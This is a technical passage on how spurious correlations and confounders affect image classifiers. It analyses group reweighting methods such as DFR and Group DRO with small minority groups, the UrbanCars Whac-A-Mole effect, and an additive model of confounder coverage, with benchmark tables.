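To give these four groups equal influence, a method has to count each minority image 49 times as heavily as a majority image. The 8 images then carry the total weight of 392, but the group's mean loss is still an average over 8 images, with the same random error as before. The effective sample size expresses the loss of precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of equally weighted examples whose mean loss would be as precise as the weighted mean. If the losses are independent and each has variance σ², their weighted mean has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)². An unweighted mean of n losses has variance σ²/n, so the two variances are equal when n = (Σw)²/Σw², which is n_eff. For weights that sum to 1, such as AFR's, this reduces to 1/Σw².

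With a weight of 1 for each of the 784 majority images and 49 for each of the 16 minority images,

n_eff = (784 + 16 × 49)² / (784 + 16 × 49²) = 1,568² / 39,200 ≈ 63.

The 800 images therefore have an effective sample size (n_eff) of about 63. For four groups with equal total weight, n_eff is 16/Σ(1/n_g), where n_g is the number of images in group g. The smallest groups dominate that sum, so more majority images would hardly help. Even with a million images in each majority group, n_eff would be only 64, whereas adding eight images to each minority group would raise it from 63 to 123. The same weighting on Waterbirds leaves an effective sample size of about 650 out of 4,795.

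DFR uses even fewer images here because it keeps only 8 from each group, or 32 in total. The last layer of the ResNet-18 that Delzer and Bender used receives 512 features per image. As long as the 32 feature vectors are linearly independent, a last layer can fit any labels assigned to them, so a perfect fit is weak evidence that the layer uses the core feature. Gradient descent without a penalty also changes each class's weights only along combinations of these 32 vectors. In the 480 directions orthogonal to them, the weights stay as ERM set them, including any part of the background's influence that lies there. The original DFR counters the first problem with an L1 penalty.

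### Measuring accuracy on a handful of images

Small groups also make it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. If a model's true accuracy on a group is p, an estimate from n independent images has the standard error

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model's true accuracy on a group is 80 percent, the standard error of its accuracy measured on 8 images is 14 percentage points. The validation sets in the study have 2 images per minority group, so the measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. A model with a true accuracy of 80 percent scores 100 percent with probability 0.64, 50 percent with probability 0.32 and 0 percent with probability 0.04. A model that guesses at random between two classes scores 100 percent with probability 0.25.

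Average group accuracy (AGA) reduces this only slightly. With four groups, misclassifying one minority image in the validation set lowers AGA by 12.5 points, and worst-group accuracy (WGA) changes in even larger steps. The standard error of AGA is about 10 points when the true accuracy on both minority groups is 80 percent.

The more models a researcher compares, the more likely one is to look good by luck. Suppose 20 candidate models guess at random on both minority groups. Each has a 1/16 chance of classifying all four minority validation images correctly, so if their errors are independent, the probability that at least one does is 0.72. Real candidates make similar errors, which lowers this probability, but a large search over settings still favours lucky models.

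Delzer and Bender trained an ERM network on tumour images from Camelyon17. Its validation accuracy was 99.0 percent and its validation AGA was 75.0 percent. Each minority group had only two validation images, which means that the network got both images right in one group and both wrong in the other. On a large balanced test set, its AGA was 55.3 percent.

### A lower bound for all methods

*Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can extract more from the majority examples than undersampling (another name for subsampling) does. "Minimax" means that methods are compared by their error on the least favourable distribution in a given class.

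In the proof, the input x is a number between 0 and 1, and there are two classes. Both groups have the same P(y | x) but tend to occur at different values of x. The method has no prior information about P(y | x) except that it is smooth, meaning that the class probabilities change gradually with x. Both groups count equally at test time.

The proof constructs a family of rules that are hard to tell apart. It divides the interval into K cells and sets the probability of class 1 in cell j to (1 + v_j φ)/2, where φ is a small deviation with a fixed shape and the sign v_j is +1 or −1 at random. A classifier needs the sign to predict well in that cell, and only the training examples provide information about it. The error above the best achievable level is then at least

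¼ ∫ P_test(x) |φ| exp(−KL) dx.

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training sets that the two signs would produce. It measures how well the sign can be inferred from the training data. When it is close to zero, the classifier can do little better than guessing.

The orders of magnitude show which examples count. Smoothness limits φ to about 1/K, so a training example in the cell adds about 1/K² to the divergence. Where only the minority group occurs, a cell contains about n_min/K examples, and the divergence is about n_min/K³. Choosing K close to the cube root of n_min keeps the divergence small, and an excess error of order

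1/K ≈ n_min^(−1/3)

remains. The number of majority examples does not appear in this expression. Halving the error takes eight times as many minority examples.

Majority examples help only where the groups overlap. If a share τ of them falls where the minority group occurs, the effective number of examples there is roughly n_min + τ n_maj. With 8 minority and 392 majority examples, an overlap of 1 percent adds about 4 examples, and an overlap of 50 percent adds 196. When the overlap is small, subsampling achieves the best possible rate, so discarding the surplus majority examples increases the error by at most a constant factor.

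The theorem assumes that, apart from smoothness, data from one region gives a method no information about distant regions. Photographs differ because a waterbird looks much the same on land as on water. A network that represents the bird separately from the background can apply what it learned from 1,057 waterbirds on water to those on land. This probably explains why 56 images are enough for a WGA above 90 percent on Waterbirds. The bound therefore does not predict failure on images, but it does imply that a method can beat subsampling only if the groups overlap or the method uses further knowledge about how they are related.

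### Nine datasets with very small groups

Delzer and Bender used five image datasets, two of them new here. Squares is a synthetic dataset in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and background brightness is the confounder. Follicles consists of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The task is to tell primordial follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells, and follicle size is the confounder. The other three are the smiling faces with the watermark, the CelebA hair-colour task and a version of Camelyon17 with only two hospitals.

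Each source except Follicles comes in two versions. In the symmetric version, the confounder agrees with the label in 98 percent of the images in each class, so the groups have 392, 8, 8 and 392 images. In the asymmetric version, the confounder is evenly split in one class and takes one value in 98 percent of images in the other, so the groups have 200, 200, 392 and 8 images, and only one is a minority group. Including Follicles in its original form, there are nine dataset versions.

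The researchers trained one ResNet-18 per version by ERM, from random starting weights, and applied every correction method to that same network. Group DRO updated all layers, although it normally trains a network from scratch. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both compute the confounder's direction in the representation. P-ClArC removes this direction by projection, while RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to it. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) adds edited images that a teacher has judged. The four methods other than CFKD used group labels and selected their final model by validation AGA. CFKD used no group labels, but its teacher was a model trained on group-balanced data, which gave CFKD a different kind of outside information.

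The table gives test results with the true group labels. Each cell contains AGA and then WGA, in percent.

| Dataset version | ERM | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
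| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
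| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

DFR raised AGA by an average of 4.2 points over the nine versions, and Group DRO raised it by 6.6. The average gains were larger for P-ClArC (10.6), RR-ClArC (14.3) and CFKD (19.4). Group DRO raised WGA by 26 points on average, about as much as P-ClArC and twice as much as DFR. CFKD had the highest AGA on six versions. But on asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left AGA unchanged and lowered WGA, while DFR had the best AGA and Group DRO the best WGA.

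A higher WGA did not always mean that a network had learned the core feature well. On symmetric Squares, Group DRO raised WGA from 1.8 to 50.3 percent, but AGA was 61.3 percent, so accuracy on the two majority groups averaged at most 72 percent. The network made fewer errors on minority images but more on majority images, and its decision boundary became irregular. On CelebA Blond, neither DFR nor Group DRO raised AGA by more than a point. Delzer and Bender suggest that 8 photographs cannot represent a group as varied as blond men.

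### The same test with inferred labels

Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy, the heatmap-clustering method. It produced usable labels for only five of the nine versions. Even for those five, automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers had to draw the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps.

Small groups were one reason SpRAy had trouble separating the intended groups. On Camelyon17, it separated the few images that contain a black bar from the rest, instead of separating the images by hospital. On CelebA Blond, it often grouped the faces by background colour. On symmetric Smiling, it assigned 42 images to the two minority groups, but only 13 of them belonged there.

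The next table gives AGA and WGA with these labels, which do not affect CFKD.

| Dataset version | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
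| Follicles | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

The study's text lists symmetric Smiling among the omitted versions, but its results table includes it and omits the asymmetric version. The table is evidently right, since its ERM values match those of the symmetric version and the study's overview of label quality has SpRAy labels only for the symmetric version.

With the poor labels, DFR's average gain in AGA on these five versions was 2.0 points, down from 5.9 with the true labels, while Group DRO's fell only from 7.3 to 6.5. On symmetric Smiling, Group DRO's WGA was higher with the poor labels (40.8 percent) than with the true ones (4.8 percent). Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to model selection on two validation images per minority group.

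The Squares results show roughly how large this noise is. SpRAy's labels were almost perfect there, so the second experiment nearly repeats the first. DFR and Group DRO stayed within about 5 points of their earlier results on both measures. But P-ClArC's WGA on the asymmetric version fell from 63.0 to 32.2 percent, and RR-ClArC's on the symmetric version rose from 53.6 to 75.2 percent. These two methods have many more settings to tune, so chance can affect their results more. On Follicles with true labels, P-ClArC's chosen model had a test AGA of 76.6 percent, although another way of computing the confounder's direction would have given 81.1 percent. The study reports no spread over repeated runs, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

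### Why DFR changed so little

DFR should learn from images that are new to the network, but Delzer and Bender took its 32 images from the training set. Holding images out would have left the ERM network with even fewer minority examples, and giving DFR extra images would have been unfair to the other methods. They acknowledge that this choice probably made DFR less effective. In most versions, the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and hardly changed the last layer. Group DRO also started from a network with little training loss.

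An experiment by LaBonte and colleagues suggests that it matters a great deal whether the last layer is retrained on the training data or on held-out data. They tried both, with balanced classes. Retraining on the training data left WGA within 2 points of ERM on all four standard benchmarks. Held-out data raised WGA from 66.3 to 73.0 percent on CelebA and from 60.2 to 77.9 percent on CivilComments, but lowered it on MultiNLI.

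Delzer and Bender's version of DFR also lacked the L1 penalty and the averaging over ten draws, and it adjusted the existing last layer instead of fitting a new one. Its features may also have been worse, because Kirichenko and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while Delzer and Bender's network was trained from scratch on 800 images, of which 16 or fewer contradicted the confounder.

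The results therefore do not measure the effect of group size alone, though training data is reused partly because groups are small. Anyone with 8 minority images has to divide them among learning the features, retraining the last layer and choosing the model.

### Gains from few worst-group examples

LaBonte and colleagues varied the amount of worst-group data in the reweighting set. They started from a group-balanced set and replaced part of the worst group with examples of the same class from another group, which kept the total size and class balance the same. On CelebA, the full set has 92 people from each group, and the set with 25 percent of the worst-group data has 23 blond men and 161 blond women. The table shows WGA in percent.

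| Worst-group data kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no retraining | 72.4 | 44.1 | 63.8 | 67.4 |
| 2.5% | 53.5 | 61.1 | 75.3 | 67.3 |
| 12.5% | 63.1 | 72.0 | 75.5 | 67.6 |
| 25% | 73.6 | 78.2 | 75.5 | 67.8 |
| 50% | 83.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 67.9 |
| 100% | 90.4 | 88.7 | 76.1 | 68.3 |

The CelebA results are the best evidence that reweighting can work even when a group is small. With about a dozen blond men in the reweighting set, worst-group accuracy was 28 points higher than with ERM, and with two or three it was 17 points higher. LaBonte and colleagues write that the first quarter of the worst-group data produces 67 percent of the total improvement, averaged over the four datasets. However, their detailed figures show an average of 56 percent for the first quarter, and 67 percent when 37.5 percent of the data is used.

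Part of this gain comes from balancing the classes. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rises by more than 11 points once the classes are balanced, and then barely changes with the amount of worst-group data. Hill and colleagues add that ERM with upsampled classes, the starting point for some of the 2023 results, does unusually badly on CelebA and CivilComments, which left retraining more room to improve on it.

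Waterbirds shows the opposite pattern. Its full reweighting set has only about 33 images per group, so 25 percent is about 8 images in each minority group, the same number as in Delzer and Bender's experiments. At that size, retraining was barely better than ERM. With less worst-group data it was much worse, and at 2.5 percent the set contained no worst-group images.

The features in these experiments came from pretrained networks and full training sets. On CelebA, the network had already been trained on 1,387 images of blond men, and only the last layer had to learn from a dozen. A few examples can therefore correct the weighting of good features, which is easier than learning both the features and their weights from eight images. LaBonte and colleagues expect their own methods to do poorly when the data contain no minority examples.

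Results on Follicles also suggest that DFR benefits from larger groups. The smallest group has 93 training images, which gives a reweighting set of 372. Delzer and Bender found that DFR raised AGA on Follicles by 10.2 points, its largest gain on any dataset, and reached the highest WGA of all the methods. The ERM network classified only 81.6 percent of the reweighting set correctly, so enough loss remained to change the last layer. But the confounder agrees with the label in only about 82 percent of the images, which also makes the task easier. The test set has only about 150 images, and four methods share a WGA of exactly 66.7 percent, which suggests that the worst group is very small. DFR also had the best AGA on Asymmetric Camelyon17 with only 8 images per group, which complicates the link between group size and performance.

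### DFR on skin images

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on medical images under better conditions. They used photographs of skin lesions from the international ISIC archive, classed as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch on the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do, so one of the four groups, malignant with a patch, is empty.

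The researchers filled the empty group by pasting patches onto 60 malignant images in the validation set and 479 in the test set. The validation set then had 60 images per group. They extracted features with a pretrained ResNet-50. The table shows mean accuracy over five runs.

| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
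| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that DFR raises worst-group accuracy from 64.4 to 85.8 percent, but both figures are for the group on which ERM does worst. Under the usual definition, which takes each model's own worst group, the worst group after DFR is benign lesions without a patch, and worst-group accuracy rises to 77.7 percent. That is still a gain of 13 points, but the error rate on these benign lesions rose from 5.7 to 22.3 percent, almost four times as many false alarms.

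DFR's gain may come more from correcting the class imbalance than from correcting the confounding by patches. The training set contains 14,445 benign images and only 1,914 malignant ones. ERM also does not seem to have taken a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, because pasting one onto malignant images left its accuracy on them unchanged. After DFR, accuracy was higher with a patch than without one in both classes, possibly because the new last layer distinguishes real patches from pasted ones, a difference that would again predict the class.

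Le and colleagues also examined which features the new last layer used. On average, DFR set 96 percent of the weights to zero, compared with 65 percent on Waterbirds. It discarded some features that responded mainly to patches and kept some that responded only to the lesion. But it also kept features that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A last layer can only weight such a feature as a whole, so a larger balanced set would not separate its two roles. The researchers caution that the activation maps used in this analysis may be inaccurate and that the findings may not apply to other datasets.

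## Several confounders at once

In the skin-lesion archive, a single confounder left one of four groups empty. Most photographs contain several features that could accompany a label, such as the background, other objects or a watermark. Each additional confounder with two values splits every group in two, so C classes and k such confounders give C·2^k groups.

Suppose each class has 4,000 training images, and each confounder agrees with the label in 95 percent of them, independently of the other confounders. The group in which all k confounders disagree with the label then has an expected size of 4,000 × 0.05^k images per class.

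| Confounders (k) | Groups with two classes | Expected images per class with all confounders reversed | Probability of no such image in a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 200 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | less than 0.01% |
| 3 | 16 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 4 | 32 | 0.025 | 98% |

With four confounders, about 3,258 of the 4,000 images have none reversed. Each of the four groups with one reversal has about 171 images, and each of the six groups with two reversals has about 9. The four groups with three reversals average about half an image each. Collecting more data of the same kind hardly helps, because getting even eight images with all four confounders reversed would require about 1.28 million images per class.

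Reweighting cannot act on a group with no examples. Group DRO cannot compute a loss for it, and DFR would have to cut every other group to zero examples to match it. The calculation is pessimistic if reversals tend to occur together, for instance because photographs that are unusual in one way are often unusual in others, and optimistic if they tend not to.

### UrbanCars and the Whac-A-Mole effect

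*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two confounders, the background and a second object. Each image shows a car in the centre and the other object on the right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country backgrounds include forest and field roads. Urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and country objects include cows and horses.

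In the training set, the background and the object each agree with the class 95 percent of the time, independently of each other. Of the 4,000 images in each class, 3,610 have both in agreement, 190 have only the background reversed, 190 have only the object reversed and 10 have both reversed. Weighting the eight groups equally would reduce the effective sample size from 8,000 to about 290. The validation and test sets contain all eight groups in equal numbers.

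WGA mostly reflects the groups with both confounders reversed, so it doesn't show how much a model relies on each confounder. Li and colleagues therefore report three gaps. Each gap is the accuracy on the groups with a particular reversal minus the in-distribution accuracy, which weights the groups by their share of the training set. The table gives all values in percentage points and lists JTT twice, with different training lengths for its first model.

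| Method and confounder labels used | In-distribution accuracy | Background reversed | Object reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| DFR, both | 89.7 | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
| DFR, background only | 97.4 | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| DFR, object only | 97.4 | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Group DRO, both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group DRO, background only | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
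| Group DRO, object only | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling, both | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Subsampling, background only | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling, object only | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| JTT, one pass | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, two passes | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Last-layer ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

ERM loses 15.3 points of accuracy when the background is reversed, 11.2 when the object is reversed, and 69.2 when both are, which leaves it at 28.4 percent. When only one confounder is misleading, the car and the other confounder together usually outweigh it, but the car alone rarely outweighs both confounders.

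Methods that balanced only one confounder relied more on the other, which Li and colleagues call the Whac-A-Mole effect. It was strongest with subsampling. Balancing the classes and objects leaves about 800 training images, in which the object no longer predicts the class but the background still does 95 percent of the time. A model trained on these images was right on only about a third of the images with just the background reversed. The effect was milder with DFR, whose object gap grew from 11 to 14 points after it balanced the background.

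Using labels for both confounders avoided the effect, but the small groups then limited DFR. Subsampling kept 10 images per group, about 80 in total, and in-distribution accuracy fell to 71.1 percent. DFR still lost 45.2 points when both confounders were reversed. Alavi repeated the UrbanCars comparison and measured a loss of only 3.6 points for DFR, with a WGA of 86.9 percent.

The reweighting set is the most likely reason for this difference. Li and colleagues list DFR among the methods that use training labels, so their version probably used a balanced set of training images. Alavi took the set from the validation data, which has 125 images in every group. The two studies also trained their networks differently, and Alavi's ERM network started with a somewhat smaller gap (61.4 points). Still, the comparison suggests that DFR can handle two confounders when every group is well represented.

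### A last layer for each kind of edit

The last-layer ensemble in the table is Li and colleagues' own method. It requires a list of the confounders and a way to edit each one, but no labels on individual images. For UrbanCars, the edits swap backgrounds and objects between the classes.

1. Train one last layer on the original images and another on each type of edited image, all using the same features.
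2. Train a further layer to recognise which type of edit an image has undergone.
3. At test time, use the output of that further layer to decide how much each last layer contributes to the class scores.

The separate layers are there because an edit that removes one confounder can make another more visible. Li and colleagues encountered this on ImageNet, where they discovered that many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, a confounder that nobody had added on purpose. When they put a similar watermark on all validation images, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Repainting images in other styles, a common way to reduce reliance on texture, left the watermark intact and sometimes made it more prominent.

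With watermark, texture and background edits together, the ensemble relied less on all three confounders than ERM did. A single last layer trained on all the edits relied more on the watermark and the background than the ensemble, while the two measures of texture reliance differed on which was better. When the separate layers were averaged equally, the watermark lowered accuracy by 17.8 points instead of 6.2. The layer that recognises the type of edit therefore matters, but it can only recognise types for which someone supplied an edit.

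Some of the ImageNet evidence for the Whac-A-Mole effect is weak. Li and colleagues count any increase in a gap relative to ERM, even one from 5.19 to 5.34 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so each image accounts for 2 points, and several of the reported increases come from one to three images. The UrbanCars effects are far larger, and Alavi's replication confirms one of them. On UrbanCars, JTT reduced the background gap to 1.2 points but widened the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4.

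### When nobody has labelled the confounders

Inferring groups from a first model is harder with two confounders because no single stopping point for that model exposes both equally well, as the two JTT rows in the table show. After one pass through the data, the ERM model's predictions matched the background in 82.6 percent of validation images and the object in 60.6 percent. After two passes, both figures were between 71 and 72 percent. An error set collected after one pass therefore contains mostly images with a reversed background. The second model then learns to rely less on the background and more on the object. One more pass changes the composition of the error set and reverses the outcome. EIIL, which also infers groups from an early model, showed the same switch.

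ExMap, which clusters heatmaps, doesn't depend on such a stopping point. Chakraborty and colleagues tested it on UrbanCars with one confounder and with both, and report that it is effective in each case. UrbanCars suits the method because the car, the object and the background occupy different parts of the image, so a heatmap can show which of them the model used. ExMap also chooses the number of clusters from the data, so it can find more than two. But it clusters validation images, and the UrbanCars validation set includes 125 from each group. If that set had the training proportions, it would have only one or two images per class with both confounders reversed, too few to form a cluster.

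The balanced validation set probably helped ShortcutProbe as well. In Alavi's comparison, ShortcutProbe reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5 percent on UrbanCars without group labels and kept all three gaps below 4 points. Alavi chose its settings by plain accuracy, which penalises reliance on either confounder when the validation set is balanced.

More groups can cause difficulty even without more confounders. Joshi and colleagues compared eight methods on datasets with up to 16 groups and concluded that, for all of them, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy is harder to close as the number of groups grows. On the late-confounder version of SpuCoSun, which has 16 groups, the gap was 9.2 points with group balancing and 12.6 points with DFR. Each class in these datasets has one confounding feature, so the results don't show what happens when several confounders act on the same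 image.

Part of the gap is statistical, because the minimum of many noisy measurements is lower than the minimum of a few. If all groups had the same true accuracy and each measurement had a standard error of 3 points, measured WGA would be about 3 points too low with four groups and about 5 points too low with 16. Tuning also matters more. Joshi and colleagues found that a poor choice of settings, even from a sensible range, could lower WGA by more than 70 points.

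All these tests measure reliance on confounders that the researchers already knew about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that such tests can confirm that a model avoids particular confounders, but not that it uses the core feature. A model that has stopped using the background may have switched to another confounder for which the test set has no groups.

### An additive rule for each group

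Alavi derives the Whac-A-Mole effect from a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature x_c takes the same two values and equals the label with probability p, while confounder x_j equals the label with probability ρ_j. All features are independent given the label.

If x_j = +1, the probability of observing it is ρ_j when the label is +1 and 1 − ρ_j when it is −1. It therefore contributes ln(ρ_j/(1 − ρ_j)) to the log-odds of the label +1, and x_j = −1 contributes the same amount with the opposite sign. Writing λ(u) for ln(u/(1 − u)), and adding the contributions because the features are independent given the label, gives

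ln [P(y = +1 | x) / P(y = −1 | x)] = λ(p) x_c + Σⱼ λ(ρ_j) x_j.

Logistic regression with unlimited data learns exactly these weights. Now consider a group in which the core feature is correct, some confounders agree with the label and the rest are reversed. Its margin, the log-odds in favour of the right class, is

M = λ(p) + Σ_agreeing λ(ρ_j) − Σ_reversed λ(ρ_j),

and the model classifies the group correctly if M is positive.

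Editing the training images so that a confounder takes either value at random sets its ρ_j to 0.5. Since λ(0.5) = 0, the confounder drops out of both sums. Alavi calls such a confounder covered, and coverage is the set of confounders that the edits vary. The other weights stay the same, so the edits affect each group only by removing that confounder's term.

In an example with a core feature at p = 0.85, a background at ρ = 0.95 and a watermark at ρ = 0.90, the weights are 1.73, 2.94 and 2.20 respectively. The table gives each group's margin for every choice of coverage.

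| Group | Nothing covered | Background covered | Watermark covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree | 6.88 | 3.93 | 4.68 | 1.73 |
| Only background reversed | 0.99 | 3.93 | −1.21 | 1.73 |
| Only watermark reversed | 2.48 | −0.46 | 4.68 | 1.73 |
| Both reversed | −3.41 | −0.46 | −1.21 | 1.73 |

With neither confounder covered, the model misclassifies only the group with both confounders reversed. Covering the background raises that group's margin from −3.41 to −0.46, so the group is still misclassified. It also lowers the margin of the group with only the watermark reversed from 2.48 to −0.46, so the model now misclassifies that group too. In that group, the background had agreed with the label, and the core feature could not outweigh the watermark without it. Covering the background therefore leaves WGA at 0 and lowers average group accuracy from 75 to 50 percent, although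 the model is closer to a solution. When the watermark is covered as well, the model classifies every group correctly.

If a confounder agrees with the label in a group, covering it lowers the group's margin by the confounder's weight. If the group's margin was positive but no larger than that weight, the model starts misclassifying the group. The worst group's margin equals the core feature's weight minus the weights of all uncovered confounders, so it can only rise as coverage grows. Full coverage is not always needed to classify every group correctly. If the watermark agreed with the label only 80 percent of the time, its weight would be 1.39, less than the core feature's 1.73, and covering the background alone would be enough.

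Robustness lowers average accuracy here because the core feature is imperfect. On data like the training set, the model with nothing covered follows the majority of the three features and is right 97.4 percent of the time. With the background covered, it follows the watermark and is right 90 percent of the time. With both covered, it follows the core feature and is right 85 percent of the time. Anyone selecting models by average accuracy would reject each step toward robustness.

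Alavi proves the same additive rule for the maximum-margin solution on data without noise, with squared feature sizes in place of the log-odds. The rule assumes that every training image has been edited. If only half have, a confounder that matched the label 90 percent of the time now matches it 70 percent of the time and keeps a weight of about 0.85 instead of zero. In simulations of this case, only 35 percent of the predicted losses occurred, so incomplete editing weakens both the intended correction and its side effect.

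An experiment with photographs supports the directions that the rule predicts. Alavi added a semi-transparent watermark to a version of Waterbirds and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The agreement rates were the same as in the example, 95 percent for the background and 90 percent for the watermark. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Group | Nothing covered | Background covered | Watermark covered |
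|---|---|---|---|
| Only background reversed | 91.9 | not given | 86.2 |
| Only watermark reversed | 97.3 | 93.5 | not given |
| Both reversed | 66.5 | 93.4 | 85.8 |

Covering both confounders raised WGA to 98.2 percent. The losses of 4 to 6 points are much smaller than in the worked example, probably because a pretrained network recognises most birds easily, which gives the core feature a larger weight.

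The rule also fits the UrbanCars results. Every method there that balanced a single confounder widened the gap for the other, yet each classified more images correctly than ERM when both confounders were reversed.

### Filled groups or balanced confounders

A linear last layer on fixed features doesn't need an example of every combination of confounders to learn to ignore them. Reweighting such a layer can therefore still work with three or four confounders, even though some groups in the table of group sizes are then empty.

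At the best layer that uses only the core feature, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight on confounder j is the average of r·x_j, where r depends only on the label and the core feature. If x_j is +1 and −1 equally often for every combination of label and core feature, the terms cancel and the derivative is zero. When this holds for every confounder, no layer that uses the confounders can have a lower loss, because the logistic loss is convex. The 2^k combinations of confounder values need not all occur.

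With four confounders and 4,000 images per class, the six groups with exactly two reversals contain about 54 images per class. Each confounder is reversed in three of these six groups, so a set of these images balances all four confounders, although it contains no image with three or four reversals. The 686 images with a single reversal would not suffice by themselves, because reversing every confounder half the time requires an average of two reversals per image.

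In this small set, two confounders always point to the right class and two to the wrong one, so adding the same amount to all four weights changes no prediction on the set, but it does change predictions when all four confounders are reversed. A penalty on the size of the weights, as in DFR, removes this shared amount, whereas a layer adjusted from ERM's weights without a penalty would keep it. Alavi's theorem for the maximum-margin solution has a similarly mild condition, namely that some pattern of agreements and reversals occurs in the data together with its exact opposite.

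Whether it is enough to balance each confounder separately depends on how the network represents them. Suppose that half of the urban cars have both an urban background and an urban object and half have neither, while every country car has exactly one of the two. Each confounder is then evenly split in both classes. But a feature that encodes whether background and object match separates the classes perfectly, and the last layer would use such a feature if the network provided it. Only data that balances the combinations of background and object can prevent this.

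It is unclear how often networks represent combinations in this way. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing transformers' reliance on several confounders, notes that one token (the unit of text or image a transformer processes) can contain information about more than one confounder, and describes the effects of interactions between confounders as unknown. The argument also fails if a confounder is correlated with how hard the core feature is to recognize, for example if birds on water are usually farther away. It does not cover representations that lack the core feature.

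### Four confounders at once

Alavi's largest controlled experiment has the same group sizes as the table at the start of this section. The task is to tell cats from dogs in small CIFAR-10 photographs, with 4,000 training images per class. A program adds four confounders to each image: a black or white patch in one corner, a faint red or blue tint, a coloured border and a barely visible pattern of stripes. Each agrees with the label 95 percent of the time. The program can redraw any image with any combination of confounders, so Alavi can test every combination on all 2,000 test images, including combinations that the training set lacks.

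The network was a ResNet-18 trained from random starting weights. The table gives mean accuracies over five runs, in percent.

| Method | WGA | Accuracy on images like the training set |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 | 99.2 |
| JTT | 0.2 | 98.6 |
| Group DRO | 34.4 | 60.1 |
| DFR | 43.6 | 63.6 |
| Exact edits, last layer only | 19.0 | 67.4 |
| Exact edits, whole network | 71.3 | 73.4 |

Random guessing would give 50 percent accuracy on every group, so none of the reweighting methods beat guessing on the worst group. A network that uses only the animal is right about 73 percent of the time on these images, so the exact edits came close to the best possible result.

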